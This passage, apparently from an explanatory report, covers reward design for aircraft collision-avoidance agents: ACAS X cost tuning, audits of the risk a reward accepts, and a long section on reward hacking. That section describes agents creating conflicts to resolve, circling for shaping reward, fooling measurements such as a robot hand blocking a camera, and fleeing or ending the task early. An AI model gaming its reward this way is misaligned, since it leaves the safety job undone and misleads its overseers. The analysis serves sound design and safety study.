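With m/C = 0.01, the agent manoeuvres only if doing so lowers the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point, so it will make up to 100 manoeuvres to prevent one collision. With m/C = 0.001, the threshold falls to a tenth of a percentage point, and the agent will make up to 1,000.

The table applies the rule to the running example, with an NMAC in place of a collision. Closest approach is 30.8 s away, and the crosswise velocity error again has a standard deviation of 5 m/s. The available manoeuvre would add 100 m to the miss distance.

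| Predicted miss distance | Chance of an NMAC | Reduction from the manoeuvre | m/C = 0.01 | m/C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 392 m | 5.9% | 4.6 points | manoeuvre | manoeuvre |
| 550 m | 0.49% | 0.43 points | hold course | manoeuvre |
| 700 m | 0.02% | 0.02 points | hold course | hold course |

### Why waiting can be better

The one-step rule compares manoeuvring now with never manoeuvring, but an agent can usually wait and decide later. In the running encounter, the same velocity error matters less after ten seconds, so if the predicted miss distance is still 392 m by then, the chance of an NMAC is only about 1%. But waiting those ten seconds also increases the velocity change needed to stay outside the 4,000-ft circle from 27 m/s to 41 m/s.

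In a simpler numerical example of this trade-off, there is a 10% chance that an intruder is on a collision course, and the agent will know for certain in five seconds. Manoeuvring now would prevent 99% of the collisions, and manoeuvring in five seconds would prevent 98%. The penalty for a collision is 1 point.

| Plan | Chance of a collision | Average number of manoeuvres | Cost if m = 0.01 | Cost if m = 0.001 |
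|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never manoeuvre | 10% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Manoeuvre now | 0.1% | 1 | 0.011 | 0.0020 |
| Wait, then manoeuvre if necessary | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0021 |

The one-step rule recommends manoeuvring now for either value of m. With m = 0.01, waiting is much better, because it avoids nine manoeuvres out of ten and adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk. With m = 0.001, avoiding those manoeuvres does not quite outweigh the extra risk. The ratio therefore affects when the agent acts as well as whether it acts.

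*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme case in which alerting now might fail to prevent a conflict, alerting at the next step would certainly succeed, and never alerting would certainly lead to a conflict. A rule that alerts when the chance of a conflict without an alert is too high would alert immediately, because that chance is 100%, although it would be better to wait one step.

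### How ACAS X works backwards from the collision

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, takes the value of waiting into account by planning for every situation in advance. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of:

- the possible states of the encounter
- the actions available in each state
- the probability of each next state after each action
- a cost for each combination of state and action

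The next state may depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything relevant from the past. For vertical advisories, *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) uses five variables: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time to a potential NMAC and the advisory already in force. It divides these into a grid of about 15 million states.

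Dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action in each state, starting at the moment of the potential collision. A state in which the aircraft collide has a high cost, and the other final states cost little or nothing. The program moves back one second and calculates the expected cost of each action from the costs it already knows:

J_k(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_(k−1)(s′) ]

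Here J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′.

Suppose a state leads to an NMAC 30% of the time without an advisory and 10% of the time with a climb advisory. If an NMAC costs 1 and an advisory 0.0025, the expected cost is 0.3 without the advisory and 0.1025 with it. The program stores the climb as the best action and 0.1025 as the cost of the state. When it moves back another second, it uses 0.1025 for every path that leads to that state, so the cost of waiting already includes the option to climb later.

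The calculation covers every possible path without listing each one. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reported that the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. In flight, the system only has to look up the costs and choose the advisory with the lowest cost.

Asmar and Kochenderfer list the costs they used after several rounds of tuning. These are the main ones:

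| Event | Cost | Events that cost as much as one NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | 1 |
| Issuing an advisory | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 | 111 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.008 | 125 |
| Weakening an advisory | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Another cost grows with the change in vertical speed, so telling a level aircraft to climb costs more than 0.0025. An advisory that requires the pilot to change vertical speed costs an extra 0.01 if the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart in height, and a separate cost of 0.03 applies beyond 1,000 ft.

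Some costs depend on events that the five variables don't record, such as how long ago an advisory began. The system adds these in flight. For example, reversing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it adds 0.05 to the ordinary reversal cost, for a total of 0.058, so an early reversal has to lower the chance of an NMAC by at least 5.8 percentage points. Other costs are infinite, including the cost of any advisory too close to the ground. An infinite cost is a prohibition, which a designer can also impose without using the reward.

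### When the policy waits and when it gives no advisory

The resulting table recommends no advisory in many states where the aircraft are close to a collision. There are two main reasons.

One reason to wait is that the better direction may be unclear. Suppose the intruder is at the same height and equally likely to drift up or down. An immediate climb would have a cost of 0.0025, and half the time the system would have to reverse it at a further cost of 0.008, giving an average of 0.0065. If the system waits until the direction is clear, the cost is at most 0.0025. Ignoring the cost of changing vertical speed, waiting is better unless the delay raises the chance of an NMAC by more than 0.4 percentage points.

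This delay appears in plots of the policy as a notch in the alerting region. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that ACAS X alerted about five seconds later than TCAS in a head-on encounter between level aircraft.

The other reason is that it may be too late for an advisory to help. In a simplified model where pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, the policy gives no advisory in the last five seconds, because one would add its own cost without changing the chance of a collision. The actual system allows for a wide range of response times, including quick ones, so it can still alert late. For an autonomous aircraft that responds immediately, the region where no advisory helps should be even smaller.

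But whether an advisory is "too late to help" depends on its cost. At a cost of 0.0025, the system withholds an advisory that would lower the chance of an NMAC by less than 0.25 percentage points. At 0.1, it would withhold one that lowered the chance from 100% to 91%. Few passengers would accept that, so a designer should check the policy in nearly hopeless cases as well as in ordinary ones.

### What happened with an alert cost of 0.1

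An early prototype by Kochenderfer and colleagues used an arbitrarily chosen alert cost of 0.1. In 2010, they tested it on 500,000 encounters simulated with a model of US air traffic based on radar data. It alerted in 13.1% of encounters, compared with 51.1% for TCAS, but its risk ratio was higher, at 0.136 compared with 0.055.

These results also let us check whether the cost was sensible. The table applies two alert costs to the same simulation results, per 1,000 encounters. The second is the later value, 0.0025.

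| System | Alerts | NMACs | Total cost at 0.1 per alert | Total cost at 0.0025 per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Prototype | 131 | 0.42 | 13.5 | 0.75 |
| TCAS | 511 | 0.17 | 51.3 | 1.45 |

By its own cost function, the prototype did worse than no system at all. An alert cost of 0.1 means that preventing one NMAC is worth at most ten alerts, but the prototype issued about 49 for each NMAC it prevented. This happened because the model used to optimise it covered only vertical motion and assumed that the aircraft would meet horizontally, whereas in the more realistic simulation most of them passed safely to one side. A designer therefore has to check the number of alerts per NMAC prevented in a realistic simulation, even if the ratio set in the reward looks reasonable.

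The comparison doesn't show what a prototype optimised for 0.0025 would have done. The prototype also couldn't strengthen or reverse an advisory, which put it at a disadvantage against TCAS whatever the alert cost.

Kochenderfer and colleagues recognised that such a ratio is difficult to choose directly, and suggested trying many values and choosing the one that gives the required level of safety. In a simpler simulation, they varied the alert cost from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 encounters at each value. With a low alert cost, about 99% of encounters ended without a conflict, but the system alerted very often. With a high alert cost, it almost never alerted, and about 80% ended without a conflict, the same as with no system.

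They also proved that no policy can have fewer conflicts than an optimal one at the same alert rate. The proof assumes that the model is correct and the grid is fine enough. In their tests the grid was coarse, and simple rules based on the current chance of a conflict sometimes did better than the optimised policy. In the case with the least random motion, those rules could prevent every conflict, while the optimised policy's conflict rate never fell below 0.6%.

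### How Lincoln Laboratory tuned ACAS X

Later versions had many costs to adjust. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In each round, a computer optimised the table for the current costs and the team simulated the result. Experts then listed the behaviour they wanted to change, and the team adjusted the costs or added new ones.

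Nuisance alerts were a major concern. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in the US data came during normal operations, and about half came from aircraft deliberately passing 500 ft above or below each other in visual conditions. A larger alert cost reduces these alerts but can have side effects. The first three versions of ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often. The team raised the general alert cost and added the cost for changing vertical speed, after which milder advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents.

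The first version also produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The final version produced about two thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

The main results compared with TCAS were:

- 59% lower collision risk, with a risk ratio of 0.0148 instead of 0.036
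- 59% fewer alerts, although one passage in the paper gives 50%
- 28% fewer disruptive alerts, meaning those that require a climb or descent
- 6% more strengthened advisories, because ACAS X starts with the mildest one that should work

Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that an earlier stage of the tuning had cut risk by 47% and alerts by 40%. At that stage, ACAS X still alerted 38% more often than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. The team later made a separate table for that procedure.

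The safety result is more convincing than the alert result. Holland and colleagues estimated the risk by testing both systems on the same millions of encounters, generated by a traffic model. They counted alerts mainly in more than 100,000 real encounters, which Kochenderfer and colleagues describe as encounters where TCAS had alerted. These encounters show how often ACAS X does not alert when TCAS does, but they leave out cases where only ACAS X would alert. The reduction in alerts across all traffic could therefore be smaller than 59%.

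TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.055 in the 2010 study, 0.090 in 2012 and 0.036 in 2013, so risk ratios from different studies are a poor basis for comparing systems.

For an autonomous aircraft, the manoeuvre cost still has to cover the time and energy a detour takes and the work it causes for controllers, though a pilot's trust matters less. Kochenderfer and colleagues add that a large deviation can create a second conflict with another aircraft. If the simulator includes that aircraft, the separation penalty already covers the second conflict, so the manoeuvre cost shouldn't count it again.

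### Tuning the reward of a learned system

Designers of ACAS X can try a new set of costs quickly because dynamic programming takes only minutes, whereas a neural network has to be retrained each time. Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, studied a network that chose horizontal and vertical manoeuvres together and took six hours to train on graphics processors.

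To reduce the number of attempts, they used a surrogate optimiser, which fits a quick-to-compute statistical model to the scores of the rewards already tried and uses it to choose the next one. The penalty for an NMAC stayed at 1, while the optimiser adjusted the penalties for manoeuvring, reversing a manoeuvre and ending one. They penalised ending a manoeuvre to stop the agent from avoiding the reversal penalty by pausing between two opposite manoeuvres.

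The score compared each network with ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones. Alerts had a weight of 80%, reversals 15% and NMACs only 5%, because many networks were alerting in almost every encounter. Tuning a reward automatically thus required another set of weights, which Cone and colleagues revised by hand as they learned which policies the score favoured.

Training was also unstable. Cone and colleagues trained three networks with each reward, and in one case the three alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. That reward penalised ending a manoeuvre as much as continuing it for about 7,500 steps, so an agent that had started a manoeuvre had little incentive to stop. This may explain some of the excessive alerting. The optimiser kept returning to such rewards because their results varied, so the team chose some of the settings by hand.

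After 147 iterations, they selected the best network from one of the more stable rewards:

| System | NMAC rate | Alert rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before tuning | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network after tuning | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning reduced NMACs by 61% and reversals by 75%, but the network still had about 2.4 times as many NMACs as ACAS Xu and alerted slightly more often. These results may overstate the network's performance, because the final test used the same encounters as the tuning.

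More learned systems have appeared since then, including the 2026 systems by Aziz and Wei and by Carvell and colleagues. These work with a separation minimum of 5 nautical miles and don't replace last-minute collision avoidance. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues still described deep reinforcement learning for that task as "often brittle" and in need of careful tuning.

### How to audit a published reward

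A reader can work out how much risk a reward accepts without training an agent. The method is to add up the total reward for three flights:

- V_safe: the ownship holds course and the intruder passes safely
- V_man: the ownship manoeuvres and avoids the intruder
- V_col: the ownship holds course and collides

The reward is indifferent between manoeuvring and holding course when the chance of a collision is

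q = (V_safe − V_man) / (V_safe − V_col)

When the probability of a collision is below q, holding course scores better on average. If the reward contains only a collision penalty C and a manoeuvre cost m, q is m/C, but other terms can change it considerably. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for a collision and 0.01 for a manoeuvre, so m/C is 0.01. It also earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.03 for the time a detour takes. Its total is 1 if it holds course safely, 0.96 if it manoeuvres and −1 if it collides, so q is 0.04/2 = 0.02, twice m/C.

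Discounting increases q further, because the collision comes after the manoeuvre. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second and a collision 30 s ahead, an immediate manoeuvre cost of 0.01 corresponds to a risk of about 0.0135.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used the same kind of check on published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared completing a trip, staying parked and crashing halfway. They could do the calculation for nine of the rewards they studied in detail, and seven of those gave a higher value to the certain crash than to staying parked.

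For each of the nine rewards, the paper calculates the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. Even under the most cautious reward, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US, by the paper's rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

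The same check applies to the reward used by Cone and colleagues. The agent receives a manoeuvring penalty at every step in which it manoeuvres and another penalty when it stops. Tuning reduced the first from 0.01 to 0.0007 and the second from 0.05 to 0.013. The table assumes one step per second, no reversals and no discounting.

| Length of manoeuvre | Accepted NMAC risk before tuning | Accepted NMAC risk after tuning |
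|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6% | 1.4% |
| 10 s | 15% | 2.0% |
| 20 s | 25% | 2.7% |
| 30 s | 35% | 3.4% |

Before tuning, the reward favoured holding course over a 20-second manoeuvre, even at a one-in-four risk of an NMAC. That fits the tests, where the untuned network alerted less and had more NMACs. Tuning reduced the accepted risk to about one in 37, which is still high for an aircraft.

Most encounters carry far less than the accepted risk, and an agent can often remove nearly all the risk with one manoeuvre, so the accepted risk doesn't predict how often NMACs will happen. But if the reward favours accepting a risk that its designer would never accept, better training will only make the agent accept it more consistently.

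One argument for a lenient penalty is that a heavy one may teach an inexperienced agent that every flight is too dangerous, so it stops exploring. A car would then stay parked, while an aircraft could manoeuvre in every encounter, as many of Cone and colleagues' networks did. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The audit should then use the final value, because the finished policy has learned to follow it.

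## How can an agent earn reward for avoidance without making flight safer?

A reward function can penalise risk sensibly and still reinforce behaviour that its designer never wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intention on the agent's part, because training strengthens any behaviour that raises the total reward, even if that behaviour doesn't reduce danger.

The evidence for reward hacking varies widely. Researchers have seen some forms in real or simulated aircraft, and others only in games or robots. They have only deduced the rest from the reward formula, which shows that the behaviour would earn more reward but not that an agent would learn it in training.

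| Behaviour | Reward that invites it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Creating conflicts to resolve | A bonus for each resolved conflict | Observed in other agents; deduced for aircraft |
| Collecting credit for moving away | Payment for gains in distance, with no charge for losses | Observed in other agents; deduced for aircraft |
| Improving the prediction but not the path | A penalty on predicted miss distance | Deduced, with a related case in a robot |
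| Hurrying through the zone | A flat charge per second | Deduced |
| Holding, leaving or ending the flight early | Penalties that stop when the agent avoids the task | Related cases in other agents; deduced for aircraft |
| Leaving avoidance to the other aircraft | A separate score for each aircraft | Partly observed in aircraft work |

### Creating conflicts to resolve

If an agent earns a bonus for each resolved conflict, it can gain reward by creating conflicts and then resolving them. Suppose it earns 1 point whenever a predicted loss of separation disappears, and loses 0.1 for each change of velocity. It can turn towards an intruder until the software predicts a conflict, then turn away again. It loses 0.2 points for the two turns, so it gains 0.8 points per cycle, while an agent that never has a conflict earns nothing.

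The turns can be tiny. In the running encounter, a relative velocity of (−100, 7) m/s gives a closest approach of 1,207 m, just inside the 1,219 m well-clear circle, and (−100, 8) m/s gives one of 1,236 m, just outside. An ownship that switched between the two every second would complete nine cycles in 18 s, earn 7.2 points and pass the intruder at about 1,222 m. If it kept the second velocity throughout, it would pass slightly further away and earn nothing.

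The agent gains reward from the cycle as long as the bonus exceeds the penalty for two turns. A manoeuvre penalty above 0.5 would stop it. But resolving a genuine conflict also usually takes two turns, one to leave the route and one to rejoin it, so the bonus would no longer exceed the penalty there either.

Agents in computer games have learned to exploit rewards in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In one, researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemies had shields that regrew, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing those enemies. In another, a boat-racing agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time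 they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

Both games had something that reappeared and gave reward again. An avoidance agent can use any nearby aircraft the same way, since a small turn is enough to create a new conflict for it to resolve.

### Collecting credit for moving away

Suppose the agent earns one unit for every metre it adds to the predicted miss distance and loses nothing when the distance shrinks. In the running example, a velocity change of about 13 m/s increases the miss distance from 392 to 800 m, which earns 408 units. The agent can then reverse the change without penalty, returning the distance to 392 m, and repeat the manoeuvre for another 408 units. Doing this three times earns 1,224 units, more than the 827 it would earn by increasing the distance to 1,219 m and keeping it there.

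Swinging the miss distance back and forth becomes harder as the intruder approaches, because the same change takes a larger change in velocity. This limits the reward an agent can earn this way from a single encounter. If the reward depends on current distance instead, an ownship flying alongside another aircraft could keep earning it by weaving in and out for as long as both stayed in the air.

The best-known case of this mistake is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained program rarely reaches the goal by chance, so they added a shaping term that rewarded riding towards it but did not penalize riding away. The program learned to ride in circles. On a circle 60 m across, for example, half of each lap brings the bicycle up to 60 m closer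 to a distant goal and earns the extra reward, and the other half takes it back without penalty.

If the penalty for losing distance equaled the reward for gaining it, each full swing or lap would add up to zero, apart from the effect of discounting. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs in which agents repeat a cycle for reward to shaping terms that don't come from a potential, a single value attached to each state.

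### Improving the prediction but not the path

A penalty on predicted miss distance changes as soon as the ownship turns, so an agent can reduce the penalty with a brief turn even if its actual path takes it no farther from the other aircraft.

Suppose the reward uses the countdown penalty, which grows as a predicted loss of separation approaches. The ownship turns so that the relative velocity becomes (−100, 8) m/s, and the penalty falls from 0.68 per second to zero. Two seconds later the ownship turns back. It avoids about 1.4 points of penalty, or 1.2 after subtracting 0.1 for each turn. But it has moved only 56 m from its original path, so the aircraft will pass at 447 m instead of 392 m, still far inside the well-clear distance.

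Keeping the new course would avoid more of the penalty than turning back, so a penalty applied every second gives the agent no reason to turn back. Another part of the reward would have to provide that reason, such as a penalty of more than 0.7 points per second for being off the route. The exploit is easier if the program checks the prediction only occasionally and the ownship can turn between checks. If the program checks every 6 s, for example, the ownship needs to be on the better course only at those moments.

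Carvell and colleagues base a penalty on the predicted minimum separation, but two other parts of their reward discourage brief turns. One penalises frequent instructions, which leads the trained program to avoid small corrections and group its instructions when it needs a large turn. The other is a final bonus that depends partly on giving each aircraft fewer than 30 instructions.

An agent can improve a measurement instead of the thing it measures, as a robot hand described by Dharna and colleagues did. People watched the hand on a screen and judged how well it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

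### Hurrying through the zone

If the penalty is a fixed amount per second inside the well-clear circle, the agent can reduce it by crossing the circle faster. Suppose the intruder in the running example has just reached the edge of the circle, and the ownship can instantly change its velocity by 20 m/s. The ownship can use that change to pass at a greater distance or to increase the relative speed along the same track.

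| Action at the edge of the circle | Miss distance | Flat charge of 1 per second | Charge for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 392 m | 22.6 | 9.1 |
| Widen the pass | 607 m | 20.3 | 6.3 |
| Increase the relative speed | 392 m | 18.9 | 7.6 |

The flat penalty favours the faster pass, which is no wider than before and leaves both aircraft less time to correct a mistake. The penalty in the last column adds up the shortfall 1 − d/R over the time inside the circle. It favours the wider pass because the shortfall shrinks as the distance grows.

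An early turn also removes the incentive to hurry. If the ownship made the same 20 m/s change at the start of the encounter, 30.8 s before closest approach, widening the pass would cut the time inside the circle to 13.7 s, and the flat penalty would be lower for turning than for hurrying. Hurrying is therefore mainly a risk when the agent detects an intruder late or has little room to turn.

*A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) uses a reward with a similar weakness to model how pilots would behave in airspace shared with drones. At each step, which lasts about 20 s, the pilot loses points for every aircraft within 500 ft and every aircraft within 5 nautical miles. The pilot also receives a fixed penalty if the intruder is getting closer, regardless of its distance or closing speed. Closing a 3 km gap at 50 m/s therefore incurs this penalty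 three times, while closing it at 150 m/s incurs it only once. The reward's terms for effort and for staying on course may outweigh this reduction.

### Avoiding the task

An aircraft that waits in an empty part of the sky won't lose separation. If the reward contains only penalties for closeness and manoeuvring, waiting there earns zero, the highest possible reward. A more general version of this problem appeared in a 2021 contest for agents that play NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. Agents almost never complete the game, so researchers commonly train them on its score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of going further.

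Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) added a penalty to discourage airborne holding in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*. They trained simulated air taxis and helicopters to keep apart in low-level corridors over New York. Every 4 s, each aircraft could change its speed, between 5 and 65 knots, or move towards another altitude lane. The reward that Brittain and colleagues published in 2020 penalized only closeness and speed changes, so an aircraft could fly at 5 knots in clear air without penalty. The 2023 reward also subtracts 0.001 at every step, so slower aircraft lose more reward because they take longer to arrive.

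A 10 km flight shows the size of the effect. The last column uses the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step.

| Speed | Flight time | Total charge | Discounted charge at departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 knots | 5 min | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| 5 knots | 65 min | 0.97 | 0.100 |

Without discounting, the slow flight's extra penalty is almost as large as the NMAC penalty of 1. With discounting, the difference is only 0.047. However long the aircraft holds, its discounted penalty from this term can't exceed 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. Flying slowly would still increase the expected reward if it cut the expected NMAC penalty by more than about 0.05. The term therefore discourages pointless holding, but an aircraft facing a crowded junction might still wait. Brittain and colleagues present the term as part of the reward's design, which isn't evidence that their aircraft learned to hold without it.

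Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) penalized delay in several ways in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. Their simulated delivery drones can slow to a stop. A drone loses 0.0001 points at every 3 s step as a time penalty, and 0.001 points at each step when it flies close to its minimum speed. The low-speed penalty is partly meant to keep drones from getting stuck. A drone still flying after 18 minutes loses 1 point, and the simulator removes it.

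These penalties have to be set relative to the 1-point penalty for an NMAC, which also removes both drones. A drone that hovered until the deadline would lose about 0.4 points while waiting and 1 at the end, a total of 1.4, so this reward treats hovering safely for 18 minutes as worse than having an NMAC at the start.

**Ending the flight early.** If an NMAC ends the flight, an agent can benefit from one when it expects to lose more by continuing. Sharifi and colleagues subtract up to 0.1 points per step when drones are between 100 and 500 m apart, and they count anything closer than 100 m as an NMAC. By their formula, a drone at a steady 150 m would lose 0.0875 points per step. After 13 steps, or 39 s, it would have lost more than the NMAC penalty plus the missed arrival bonus of 0.1. The drones don't seem to have exploited this, since they could usually slow down to increase their separation,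 and NMACs became rare during training.

**Leaving the area.** *Reinforcement learning reward function in unmanned aerial vehicle control tasks* (2022) ends an episode with a penalty of 100 points if the drone leaves an area 10 km wide and 3 km high. This deters leaving only if the expected penalty for staying is smaller. In the running encounter, a penalty of 10 points per second inside the well-clear circle would total 226 points, so an ownship near the boundary would do better to leave. At 1 point per second, the total would be only 22.6, and it would do better to stay. The choice is hardest in tasks like the study's second one, where a drone has to escape a more manoeuvrable pursuer. If the penalty for being caught were more than 100 points and capture seemed likely, flying out of the area could be the best policy.

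*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) also penalises a drone for leaving its mission airspace. The same reward penalises entering an enemy's detection range, and without the boundary penalty the drone could avoid that penalty by flying away from the mission. An agent trained to avoid traffic can likewise escape separation penalties by leaving its assigned area. A real aircraft that did this might still meet other aircraft, but the simulator would no longer count those encounters.

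### Leaving avoidance to the other aircraft

When two aircraft receive separate scores, each may do best by letting the other one turn. The table shows the earlier example, in which an aircraft loses 10 points for a detour and each aircraft loses 22.6 points for the encounter if neither turns. The first number in each cell is the ownship's score and the second is the intruder's.

| | Intruder turns | Intruder holds course |
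|---|---|---|
| **Ownship turns** | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |
| **Ownship holds course** | 0, −10 | −22.6, −22.6 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The ownship should hold course if the intruder is going to turn, and turn if it isn't. There are two stable outcomes in which one aircraft always gives way, and both are safe as long as the agents agree on which aircraft that is.

If the aircraft can't agree, another equilibrium is for each to choose at random. Each holds course with probability 10/22.6, or 44% of the time, which makes the two choices equally good for the other aircraft. Both hold course in about 20% of encounters. A heavier penalty makes this rarer. If the penalty for losing separation were 1,000 points, each aircraft would hold course 1% of the time, and both would in one encounter out of 10,000.

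With the same numbers, if the simulated intruders turn more than 56% of the time, an agent that can't predict whether each one will turn scores best by always holding course. An agent trained this way would have no avoidance behaviour to use when it met an aircraft that didn't turn. This could easily happen in a simulator where every pilot follows the proposed US rules, since those rules would often require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones.

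Sharifi and colleagues provide some evidence from a simulation of two fleets of ten drones each. The fleets shared routes near Dallas, and the drones could only change speed. Each learning fleet trained its own policy and kept it private, as competing companies would. In the tests below, all the drones had the same speed, acceleration and sensor range.

| Policies of the two fleets | Mission time, first fleet | Mission time, second fleet | NMACs per run |
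|---|---|---|---|
| Both rule-based | 5.05 min | 5.05 min | 0.53 |
| First learned, second rule-based | 5.46 min | 5.02 min | 0.14 |
| Both learned | 7.42 min | 7.54 min | 0.30 |

In the mixed test, the rule-based fleet flew about as fast as it did against another rule-based fleet, while the learned fleet took 26 s longer. This fits the game above, because the rules never change and the learned fleet has to adapt to them. Despite the unequal delays, the mixed test had the fewest NMACs.

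When each fleet used its own learned policy, most of the remaining NMACs were between fleets. NMACs between drones of the same fleet fell from 0.23 per run with the rule-based pair to 0.04, but those between fleets fell only from 0.30 to 0.26. Drones that share a policy seem to have learned to coordinate much better than drones that don't. The test doesn't show whether each fleet was waiting for the other to slow down. Sharifi and colleagues suggest instead that one drone's manoeuvre may confuse or delay another in dense traffic.

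They also found that a fleet with weaker drones took 8.94 minutes, compared with 7.23 for a fleet with stronger ones, and described this as a bias against the weaker fleet. But the weaker drones have a top speed of about 30 m/s, compared with 45 m/s for the others. At full speed over the 10.33 km route, that alone would add 1.9 minutes, more than the 1.7-minute difference in the test. Mission time therefore doesn't show that the weaker fleet did more of the avoiding.

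### A penalty that shrinks towards the centre

The collision penalty in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* is d/R inside an obstacle's radius, so as printed it falls to zero at the centre. How an agent could exploit this depends on how much room it has. The table shows the total penalty for a full pass through the 1,219 m circle at the relative speed of the running encounter, with the penalty accruing at d/R per second.

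| Miss distance | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 12.0 |
| 392 m | 13.5 |
| 670 m | 14.3 |
| 1,006 m | 12.0 |
| 1,219 m or more | 0 |

An agent that can get outside the circle should still do so. But if it turns too late to pass more than about 1,006 m away, it loses the fewest points by aiming for a direct hit. This exploit works only if the reward has no separate collision penalty, and the printed formula has none.

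A second term, which applies in a zone extending 0.4 units beyond the radius, has the same problem. The drone loses 0.3 points at the outer edge and less as it moves inwards. If the radius is below 1.33 units, the penalty becomes a bonus before the drone reaches the inner edge. A third term, which subtracts points for distance from the goal, usually outweighs this bonus, because a drone waiting near an obstacle loses about 1 point per step. Waiting there would earn a net reward only if the radius were smaller than about 0.31 units.

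It is hard to tell whether the formula is a misprint, because the text describes a penalty for coming within the radius, which fits both 1 − d/R and d/R. The second term also slopes the wrong way, which makes a single misprint less likely.

The trained drone completed about 99 to 100% of its missions when false satellite-navigation signals shifted its position by a fixed amount. But the equations that move the drone already include a repulsive force around each obstacle. The agent adjusts the strength of that force, the pull towards the goal and the heading. The drone might therefore steer around obstacles and do well in tests even if the penalty gave it the wrong incentive.

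### A reward that counts steps instead of metres

In *D3DWA* (Jooyandeh, Kobayashi and Uranishi, 2026), a small ground robot gains 0.05 points for each step that takes it away from the nearest obstacle and loses 0.05 for each step that brings it closer, regardless of the size of the change. It also gains 0.1 for getting closer to its goal, loses 0.1 for getting further away, and loses 0.02 for the time. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 2 for a collision or a timeout.

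Unlike the bicycle reward, this one charges for the way back, so a cycle with equal numbers of steps in each direction earns nothing from the obstacle term. But the size of each step doesn't matter. An aircraft could close 100 m in one step and then open the same 100 m over ten steps. It would lose 0.05 points, gain 0.5 and pay 0.22 for the time, a profit of 0.23 per cycle. The goal term can change the result:

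- If moving away from the obstacle also brings the aircraft closer to its goal, the profit rises to 1.13.
- If moving away takes it further from the goal, the cycle loses 0.67.

Travelling slowly is a simpler exploit. Each step towards the goal earns 0.08 points after the charge for time, however short the step. At ten steps per second, a 20 s trip would earn 16 points on the way and a 55 s trip would earn 44, and both would earn 50 more for arriving. Discounting counters this by making a late arrival less valuable. The direct trip has the higher discounted return at a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and the slow trip overtakes it only above about 0.998.

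The robot had little opportunity to use either exploit because its learned program only adjusts the settings of an ordinary route planner, which chooses the speed and direction. The program sets how much weight the planner gives to progress, clearance and speed, and how many seconds ahead it looks. Jooyandeh and colleagues report that the robot reached its goal in all eight simulated environments and was the fastest of six methods in six of them, so it was clearly not wasting time.

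An aircraft that controlled its own velocity would be more exposed. Even without a deliberate cycle, the obstacle term would be a poor measure of safety. With one-second steps, the ownship in the running encounter loses about 1.5 points while the intruder approaches. If the intruder remains the nearest aircraft for a minute afterwards, the ownship gains 3 points as it flies away. A pass at 20 m would give nearly the same result, unless the simulator counted it as a collision.

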